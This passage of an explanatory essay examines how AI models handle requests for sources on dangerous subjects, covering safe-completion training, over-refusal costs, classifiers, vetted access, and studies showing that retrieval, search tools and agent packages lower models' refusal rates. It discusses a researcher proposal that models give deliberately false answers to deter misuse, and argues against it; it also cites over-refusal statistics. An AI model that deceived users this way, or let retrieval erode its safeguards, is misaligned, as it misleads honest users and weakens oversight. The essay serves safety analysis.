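| Replies judged safe, experimental models | 87% | 90% |
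| Reply judged more helpful, experimental models | 30% | 53% |
| Replies judged safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| Reply judged more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |

In the automated grading, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was also better than o3 in other ways, so the experimental pair is the fairer test of the method. In that pair, safety improved on dual-use requests, changed little on malicious requests overall, and fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity.

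On 620 requests related to biological risk, the two experimental models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to these requests, 14.7 percent were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. These results are good evidence that the method reduces dangerous detail in the reply itself, but they don't show what users could find by following the reply's references.

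### When the safe alternative is what the user needs

GPT-5's reply to the firework question shows the difficulty. It declined to give figures, but told the user to consult published safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and listed the values to look for in them. A licensed technician should be working from those documents anyway, but the reply would also give someone with a harmful purpose good navigational help, because it names the documents and the technical terms.

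Yuan and colleagues present the reply as a success, and for fireworks it probably is, because the standards exist to prevent accidents and the possible harm is limited. If a model followed the same pattern on a subject where thousands could die, it might withhold a procedure but name the paper that describes it. Later research continues in this direction, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

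Some of the measured gain in helpfulness may come from pointing users to sources. The experimental safe-completion model improved most on malicious requests, by more than one point on the four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and concrete alternatives that advance the user's stated goal score 3. An increase of one point could come entirely from harmless safety advice or partly from useful references, and the average doesn't show which.

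OpenAI's policy for illicit requests includes a test that could determine whether a model should name a source. The test is whether a reply provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. If finding the right document is the main barrier, naming it clearly counts as meaningful facilitation. But the policy lists procedural guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideation as the things to assess, and help with finding information fits none of them well. Ideation comes closest, since it would cover a model that suggests a method the user had not considered.

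Graders would do better to estimate how much searching a reference saves, and for what purpose, than to treat every document a reply names as part of the reply. Counting the whole document would go too far, because a chemistry textbook contains many facts that someone could misuse.

### Five requests of rising concern

Suppose five people ask a model for sources on a subject where the worst outcome is many deaths, and none gives a reason. Four considerations help in judging their requests: how severe a harm the source could contribute to, how specific the source is, how hard it would be to find without the model, and how much the model adds by selecting it.

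| Request | Severity | Specificity | Difficulty of finding it | Selection by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general textbook | Low | Low | Very low | Almost none |
| The field's review articles | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low | A little |
| A history of a weapons programme | Moderate | Usually low | Low | A little |
| The most practical source for a restricted procedure | Very high | High | Often high | A lot |
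| A ranking of such sources by ease of use | Very high | High | Nobody may have published one | Nearly all of its value |

A model should name the textbook. Any university reading list would name it too, so a user would almost certainly find it without the model, and naming it can hardly raise anyone's chance of success. Refusing would inconvenience students without stopping anyone.

Review articles help a newcomer more, because they supply a field's vocabulary and hundreds of references. But if a user already has an 80% chance of finding a review without help, naming one can multiply their chance of success by at most 1.25. Most people who ask will also be students or scientists. The model should therefore answer, but should be more careful if the user then asks which of the review's references best explains a particular dangerous step.

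The request for a history is usually less alarming than it sounds. Histories of weapons programmes tend to deal with politics, organization and failure, and journalists and arms-control specialists need them, but a crude filter would react to the subject alone. OpenAI makes no exception for historical questions, but that rule covers steps, not book titles. An account of what a programme tried and abandoned can still help a reader avoid dead ends, a risk Judge Warren identified in the hydrogen bomb case. A model can name a scholarly history and still decline to say which approach came closest to working.

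By asking for the most practical source, the user is requesting the judgment that a newcomer lacks. The reply could be one line with no steps, so a literal reading of OpenAI's 2025 rule might allow it. Anthropic's considerations weigh against answering, because the possible harm is extreme and the counterfactual impact is large if the source is hard to pick out. Public availability matters little if the document is one of several hundred. The model should decline, and should not offer the second most practical source instead.

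The ranking is worse still, because it may not exist anywhere, even if every document on it is public, so the argument about public information doesn't apply to it. A ranking also gives the user other sources to try if one is too hard to follow. If a reader has a 40 percent chance of being able to follow any one source, and the chances are independent, the chance of following at least one of five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. To rank sources by ease of use, the model also has to compare the procedures in them, so the order gives away part of a substantive answer.

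Whether a model should help depends on the subject of a request as well as its wording. The woman with the humming footbridge could ask for a ranking of guides to silencing a railing, and any model should give her one. But under OpenAI's policy, a model should stop helping once a user clearly states a harmful intent, even with general information that it would normally provide. This is close to the standard that Bunge proposed for librarians.

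A user can also get to the ranking in small steps, by asking for reviews, then for the clearest one, then for the references that beginners find easiest. A model that judges each message separately may allow them all, so it has to consider all the requests together.

### The cost of refusing and the cost of answering

Legitimate users make all five requests. Students need textbooks and reviews, and journalists need histories. A laboratory's safety officer may need the most practical account of a dangerous procedure because a colleague is about to attempt it. Biosecurity researchers need something close to the ranking to decide which materials need the tightest controls from suppliers.

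Researchers who study misuse face the same choice when they publish. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that reporting how well novices did with models may create an attention hazard. The researchers published the result because hiding it would have slowed the development of safeguards, but they left out operational detail.

Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, is hard to summarize in one number. In that trial, only about one in ten model users indicated difficulty with safeguards, although two of the four models tested alone on the long virology task refused most or all of the prompts. To detect over-refusal, Yuan and colleagues included harmless requests that looked dangerous among their 620, but reported the result only as part of the helpfulness scores.

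Averages over all users can be especially misleading, because a rise in refusals that most users would never notice could make a model useless to a virologist. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that experimental classifiers against weapons-related questions raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If all the extra refusals fell on the 1 percent of conversations closest to the forbidden subject, 38 percent of those conversations would end in a refusal.

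The case for restriction depends on how much harm an attack could do. Suppose that refusing to rank sources makes 10,000 legitimate users each spend ten more hours searching in a year. That is 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. Suppose also that an attack would kill 1,000 people, who would each have lived another 40 years. If a year of work and a year of life count equally, which undervalues life, the refusals are justified when they have at least a 1 in 800 chance of preventing an attack that year. For an attack that would kill a million people, a chance of 1 in 800,000 is enough.

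Nobody knows the real probability, but the calculation shows why a rule that is sensible for outbreaks would be absurd for shoplifting. It also shows why refusing to name a textbook is hard to justify even on the most dangerous subjects, since the refusal wastes the time of far more people and prevents almost nothing. A rule that is too strict is also easier to correct than one that is too loose, because OpenAI or Anthropic can relax a rule within weeks but can't undo an outbreak.

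### Classifiers and access for vetted users

Developers often enforce their restrictions with separate filters called classifiers. When someone asks for sources, a biological-misuse classifier can block too little or too much. If its training examples are mostly laboratory instructions, it may let a reading list through because the list contains none. If it learns to flag the subject itself, it may block the textbook and the history as well as the ranking. To tell the five requests apart, it would need examples of each, labeled to reflect how much selection the model had done.

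Even a good classifier can't tell a safety officer from an impostor who writes like one. Trusted-access programmes therefore check users first. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes access to stronger biological capabilities, including those of its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind, for government science teams, national laboratories, academic groups, companies and biosecurity nonprofits. Institutions need suitable expertise and governance. OpenAI monitors use, requires controls on individual users, and can narrow or revoke access. It bars even approved institutions from some uses, including planning or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research on pathogens.

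This arrangement suits the ranking, because few people legitimately need it and most of them work for organizations that OpenAI could check. It is a poor fit for the textbook, because millions of people may need one and the burden of checking them all would outweigh any harm it could prevent. The people most likely to lose out fall between these two cases, such as a freelance journalist or a student at a small college, who may have a good reason for an unusual question but no institution to vouch for them. They would also have to give up the privacy that libraries have tried to protect.

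Vetting the people who ask the model doesn't control who reads the reply. A ranked list fits on one page, and a careless colleague could easily forward it. For requests like this, a programme could let approved users read the list on a supervised system but not copy it, much as the secret source list was handled in the five-group trial.

### Whether misleading answers deter better than refusals

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio suggest giving plausible but false information, which they write is often more effective than refusing. A determined user will recognize a refusal and look elsewhere, whereas a misleading answer can make the same user more confident and lead them to a dead end.

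They present this as an observation, but the trial did not test it, because it assigned no participants to receive deliberate falsehoods or refusals. Some of its other results make the idea plausible. Participants with models averaged only about 45 percent accuracy on answers in which they reported complete confidence, so many failed to notice that they were wrong. In Active Site's laboratory trial, bad advice about components also seems to have held many participants back.

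Other results suggest that the deception would often fail. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, 83.1 percent of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9 percent expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Users might therefore detect one developer's false answer by comparing it with answers from competitors' models. In Active Site's trial, where models gave bad advice, participants with models did about as well on the DNA task as the internet-only group. The bad advice may have cancelled the models' benefit without leaving participants worse off than if they had used a search engine.

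False references are probably the weakest form of deception because a user can check in seconds whether a title exists, whereas a false explanation may take weeks of laboratory work to expose. A model could instead recommend real but useless documents, which would be harder to detect.

Either tactic would conflict with both companies' principles. Newsroom America summarizes OpenAI's honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The *Claude's Constitution* summary lists being non-deceptive and non-manipulative among Claude's principles. Safe-completion training also rewards transparency in refusals.

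A developer could write an exception for dangerous subjects, but publishing it would warn attackers not to trust the answers. Keeping it secret would deceive everyone who relies on the published rules.

Legitimate users would also suffer most of the harm. The rule in the library comparison turned away 50 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose the model gave each of these people five useless documents instead of a refusal. At 15 minutes a document, the dangerous users would lose about 62 hours in total and the harmless ones 12,500. Worse, a safety officer who relied on a misleading reference could get someone hurt.

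Models already invent references by accident. If users knew that some false references were deliberate, they would have even less reason to trust the rest. When a model refuses openly, a safety officer at least knows to ask a colleague.

A user can infer from a sudden open refusal that a document matters, as Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression implies. A developer can avoid this without lying by having the model decline every request for the most practical source on a given subject, whether or not a good one exists.

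## Assistants that search, read and cite

A rule about naming sources is easiest to apply when a model recalls a title from memory, but many assistants now look things up. A retrieval-augmented system searches a collection or the web and writes its reply from what it finds, so one request can produce search terms, a shortlist, an explanation and links.

### From a humming railing to a cited reply

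Suppose the woman asks such an assistant why her new footbridge hums in the wind. The assistant begins by rewriting her question. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models can turn a conversational request into several searches, which they often send to an existing search engine. One query might pair "vortex shedding" with "railing", and another "aero-acoustic tones" with "balusters". The navigational help she most needs is with devising searches and finding technical terms, and the assistant may do both without showing her the queries.

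The search engine compares each query with its index, a stored record of what the documents contain. Keyword matching, the older method, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. In a simple version, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. If 100 of 200 documents contain "bridge" and only one contains "Parker", the weights are 0.7 and 5.3. "Parker" then counts more than seven times as much as "bridge", which is why the right word helps a searcher so much. Newer retrievers convert queries and passages into long lists of numbers, and developers train them to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so they can match "pickets" with "balusters".

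The search returns a ranked list, which the assistant may reorder into a shortlist. The assistant opens the first few pages, keeps the passages about thin bars, and rules out a dead end by dropping the page about Tacoma Narrows. If it stopped here and showed her the list, it would have given her only navigational help. It gives her a substantive answer when it goes on to write that the wind is shedding eddies from the railing wires, and it names a source when it adds a link to the Christchurch study.

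### Where pointing turns into answering

The distinction between the two kinds of help is hard to apply to such a reply, because the assistant had to find the document to explain it. In the formula for success, it has done the finding and much of the understanding. A rule against naming sources would not stop it from using them. A trial could still separate the two kinds of help by stopping the assistant after the ranking step, which would be a practical way to create the group whose model may only point to sources.

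The citations also lead the user to material that the answer leaves out. The reply may be 200 words long, while the Christchurch paper has the measured frequencies, the calculations and a list of references. If a safeguard removes a detail from the reply but leaves the link, the user can still open the paper and read it there. Even without the link, the reply may contain the technical terms she needs to find the paper.

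Most people probably don't follow the links. Kerche and colleagues write that users of language models are less likely to click through, or even to see which sources informed a reply. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *Verified Misguidance* that users rarely check the cited pages. Both papers draw on earlier research and give no rates. The drop in page views in OpenAI's 2024 trial is consistent with this, although that version of GPT-4 could not search. Links matter most to people who need more than the reply contains, including careful researchers and anyone planning something complicated.

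### Retrievers have no reluctance

Retrievers don't normally refuse harmful requests. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested six retrievers on 520 such requests. They had a language model without safety training write a passage answering each request, then mixed these passages into a large collection from Wikipedia. The best retriever ranked the matching passage first for 61 percent of the requests and in the top five for 82 percent. On two sets of harmless questions, it ranked a correct passage first for 51 and 67 percent.

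Retrievers that did better on harmless questions generally did better on harmful ones too. Two of the six were built on language models with safety training, but little of that training carried over to retrieval. When the researchers gave ten retrieved passages to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, an automated judge rated 67 percent of its replies harmful.

The 61 percent figure probably overstates how well a retriever would do with real documents. Each passage was written to answer one request, so its wording would be close to the request's. Real papers have titles like "aero-acoustic tones", and the useful part is surrounded by other material. The experiment shows that these retrievers return harmful passages when asked for them, but it doesn't measure how easily they would find dangerous material on the web.

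### Whether reading makes a model less safe

Retrieval could make a model's replies more harmful in two ways. It could find information that the model lacks, or it could make the model less likely to refuse. The second effect could occur even if the retrieved documents contained nothing dangerous.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found signs of both. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, the share of Llama 3 8B's replies that were unsafe rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly did.

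Only 5.3 percent of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. Llama 3 8B gave an unsafe reply 31.5 percent of the time with those sets and 7.9 percent of the time with the rest. But the harmless sets were 18 times as common, so they account for about 7.5 percentage points of the overall unsafe rate of 9.2 percent (0.947 × 7.9). In some of the unsafe replies from harmless sets, the model misused a harmless page, for example by rewriting an article on answering climate change denial as a speech in favour of denial. In others, it added details from memory, although it had been told to use only the documents.

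In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the two effects by choosing the documents themselves. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and checked whether the replies were correct.

| Documents supplied | Correct answers, average of five models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 6–26% |
| Including one with the answer | 66% | 41–91% |
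| On the same topic, without the answer | 12% | 4–19% |
| Random harmless documents | 2% | 0.3–3% |

For these models, having the right document roughly quadrupled the rate of correct answers, while related documents gave no overall benefit. Separate ratings of how harmful the replies were mostly showed the same pattern, although Qwen 2.5 7B became clearly more harmful when it had only related documents. This is good evidence that finding the document matters most when the model is small and the answer is a specific fact. It is weaker evidence about large models, which have memorized far more.

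*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) shows the second effect more strongly. It tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests, with and without relevant web pages, and rated the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with one. Even pages that warned against the act raised it to 2.25, while the average with pages on unrelated subjects was 1.72. The warning pages often lacked the harmful details, so the models must have supplied them from memory. Warning pages also raised the ratings of all six commercial models in the study, but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model.

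Giving a model the option of searching has a similar effect. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how often four small open models and GPT-4o-mini refused two sets of harmful requests. Averaged over the five models, refusals fell from 97 and 84 percent without search to 80 and 63 percent with Wikipedia. With one of two systems for searching the open web, they were 78 and 61 percent, so most of the drop came with access to Wikipedia alone. An instruction of a sentence or two, to consider safety before searching and again before replying, raised the web figures to 86 and 70 percent. Yu and colleagues describe such instructions as failing, which seems too harsh because this one recovered about two fifths of the lost refusals. These figures don't measure harm directly, since a reply that isn't a refusal can be harmless.

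### What the newest models do

These experiments mostly used small or old models, partly because asking commercial models harmful questions can break the companies' terms of service. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded commercial models for that reason. There is less evidence on models from 2026, but it is more reassuring.

Ceron and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real users' questions. Without search, 4.74 percent of replies contained directly usable harmful information, compared with 4.41 percent with search. The questions were ordinary ones, not attempts to cause harm, so the result shows only that search does not make everyday replies more dangerous.

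Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested five software packages that turn a language model into a scientific assistant with its own instructions and tools. They gave each model 50 openly harmful chemistry requests, three times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the three replies was harmful. With GPT-5.2, one package raised the share answered from 2 to 72 percent. The same package added 46 percentage points with GPT-5.5 and 18 with GPT-5.6 Luna. No package raised the share for GPT-6 Luna when the request was direct.

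Retrieval may not have caused these increases. The packages also changed the instructions, added context and called the model repeatedly, and Lee and colleagues don't know which change was responsible. But their results show that a developer can't test a model alone and assume that an assistant built on it will refuse the same requests.

### How often citations mislead

When an assistant cites a page, the user needs to know whether it supports what the assistant wrote. Seo and colleagues asked ten models from five companies, all with web search, 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people exchange specialist advice. They then downloaded the cited pages and had a language model compare them with the replies. They had first checked samples of that model's judgments against people's. The resulting dataset, CiteTrace, covers 761,495 citations.

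In 30.6 percent of the citations, the reply distorted the page or claimed something that was not on it. In 27.1 percent, the reply cited a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. For most models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in high-stakes fields. The researchers could download only 58 percent of the pages and missed many forums, so they consider these rates underestimates.

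A reply that distorts a page gives a wrong answer, but the page may still be the best one to read. If the page is unsuitable, even an accurate summary of it directs the user to a poor source. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.1 percent for a Claude Haiku model, so by this measure it was better at directing users to the literature. The Claude model reported its sources more accurately, distorting 12.3 percent of them compared with 42.3 percent for GPT-5.

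Seo and colleagues found that the two failures occur independently, so about half of all citations (0.694 × 0.729 = 0.51) avoid both. An error rate that high would ruin many replies for a reader who trusts them, but it barely slows a reader who checks the citations. If a reply cites eleven pages and five are sound, a reader who opens them in random order will reach a sound one after an average of (11 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 2 pages, or half an hour.

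Wrong citations reduce misuse mainly among careless attackers, who may spend weeks on a method that the source never described. They hinder careless honest users just as much, and there are far more of those. Better citations would help both groups, so a developer who relies on today's errors as a safeguard also gives up much of what makes the assistant useful.

### Where a developer can intervene

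A developer can restrict an assistant at each step of its work, and a publisher can restrict the source.

| Place | What a restriction blocks | Cost to researchers | Does an ordinary search engine undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Search terms and everything after them | Legitimate questions on the subject go unsearched | Partly, but users must supply their own terms |
| Index | Reading and linking to a removed document | Nobody can reach it through the assistant | Yes, if it is on the open web |
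| Ranking | The shortlist | Specialist work takes longer to reach | Usually, if the engine ranks it higher |
| Retrieved document | Use of that page in the reply | Histories and safety advice may disappear too | Yes |
| Final text | Explanations and combined details | Some harmless replies become vague or vanish | Partly, but users must understand the documents |
| Displayed link | One-click access | Replies become hard to check | Usually, with the terms in the reply |
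| Source itself | Access through any tool | Applications, delays and exclusions | No, unless copies are public |

In *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), blocking dangerous queries only slightly reduced harmful replies, although it seems the natural place to start because it also prevents all the later steps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to search well gave harmful replies to 32.4 percent of one set of harmful requests. Skipping searches that a judge considered unsafe lowered this to 30.5 percent, and removing unsafe documents lowered it to 31.7 percent, so the model could evidently give harmful replies without unsafe searches or documents.

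Retraining worked far better. Zhan and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers to ordinary questions, for safe and helpful replies to harmful requests, and for safe search queries. Harmful replies fell to 2.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy on a standard trivia test. The model also ran searches in response to only 22 percent of the harmful requests, down from 73 percent. But their definition of helpfulness includes "pointers to authoritative resources", so their training leaves the same gap for references as OpenAI's safe-completion training.

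Removing a document from the index doesn't remove what the model remembers of it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) measured this with 557 harmless trivia questions and 21 million Wikipedia passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered about 54 percent correctly when they could search all the passages. When the researchers removed the articles that held the answers, and the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable, the models still answered 39 percent correctly from memory. Removal would probably work better for an obscure paper than for trivia, because a model is less likely to have memorised the paper.

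The same experiment shows why articles should not be removed silently. Three other models, two from the Qwen3 family and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 64.5 percent of the questions wrongly when articles were missing and the search tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. The share fell to 10.5 percent when the tool reported that it had found nothing reliable. Silent removal thus has much the same effect as the deliberately misleading answers that some researchers have suggested.

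Lowering a document's rank is a gentler restriction. If the only useful document moved from third place to hundredth, the woman would have to read for about 24 more hours, at 15 minutes a document. An assistant could read the same hundred documents in minutes, so a lower rank mainly slows people who read for themselves. It is also hard to notice, like the missing cross-references in the Florence library.

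A stricter option is to let the assistant use only approved sites. Some assistants already draw on a narrow set. In Ceron and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 retrieved pages from only 802 websites for factual questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 5,844. A company could review 802 sites by hand, but readers would lose the information on other sites. Kerche and colleagues compared four language models with three search engines on recent events in nine Latin American countries. The search engines gave local users 41.3 percent domestic news, and the models gave them 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points less, even without any safety restriction.

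Filters on retrieved pages have to recognise danger in text that may have been written for an innocent purpose. Nawal and colleagues ran their pages through Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. It flagged 39.4 percent of the pages that directly enabled the harmful act and 18.8 percent of those that opposed it. If an assistant reads five enabling pages and the filter has an independent 39.4 percent chance of catching each one, it has about a 1 percent chance of catching all five. Filtering each page together with the request worked much better, intercepting 86.1 percent of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones, though the filter reacted more to the request than to the page.

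Summarising pages before the model reads them did not solve the problem either, since average harmfulness stayed 0.58 points above the level without retrieval. Filtering the final text was more effective. In the main experiment, it cut the share of replies with retrieval that were at least partly harmful from 47.1 to 5.1 percent, though its false-positive rate was 21 to 25 percent. That rate could be much lower for ordinary users, because the replies tested were all to harmful requests. But the replies a biosecurity researcher needs are likely to resemble the ones the filter wrongly blocked.

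Hiding the links would do little to stop a determined user, who could paste a distinctive phrase from the reply into a search engine. It would do much more harm to honest users, who need to be able to open the source and check it when three citations in ten are distorted.

### What OpenAI filtered in its research agents

OpenAI concentrated on the model and its output when it released deep research, an assistant that runs long searches and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rates the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as medium. OpenAI used further training, a blocklist and output classifiers against disallowed content, and developed new tests for such content and for privacy. It also prevented the assistant from constructing and visiting arbitrary web addresses, to counter prompt injection, in which text on a web page overrides the model's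 instructions.

The card's six areas of risk include privacy, bias and hallucination. None is specifically about directing users to dangerous sources. If any of them covers this, it is presumably disallowed content.

Newer agents do more with what they find. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published five months later, describes an agent that combines deep research with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. A filter on displayed links covers very little of what such an agent does. OpenAI treated this agent, and later GPT-5 Thinking, as High capability in biology and chemistry.

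### Restricting the source itself

Restricting an assistant can at best remove its user's advantage over the internet-only control group. Restricting the source would lower P(find) for that group too. Proposals in 2026 for tiered access to biological data would do this by keeping most data open and limiting the most dangerous data to vetted researchers.

Tiered access suits new collections of data, which an outsider would struggle to recreate. It can do little about a method already published, because copies remain and models may have memorised parts of it. It also has the drawbacks of trusted-access programmes for models. But unlike a rule for one company's assistant, it would still work if the attacker switched to a competitor's model or a library.

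The same approach can protect a list of sources. Nawal and colleagues publish the documentation and scoring rules for their benchmark, but they give its 1,405 web addresses only to identified researchers who accept terms of use. The pages are public, so the restriction mainly withholds help with finding them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that their collection does not make harmful information meaningfully easier to find, because everything in it comes from Wikipedia. Both groups may be right, since a Wikipedia article usually takes minutes to find and some of the 1,405 pages could take far longer.
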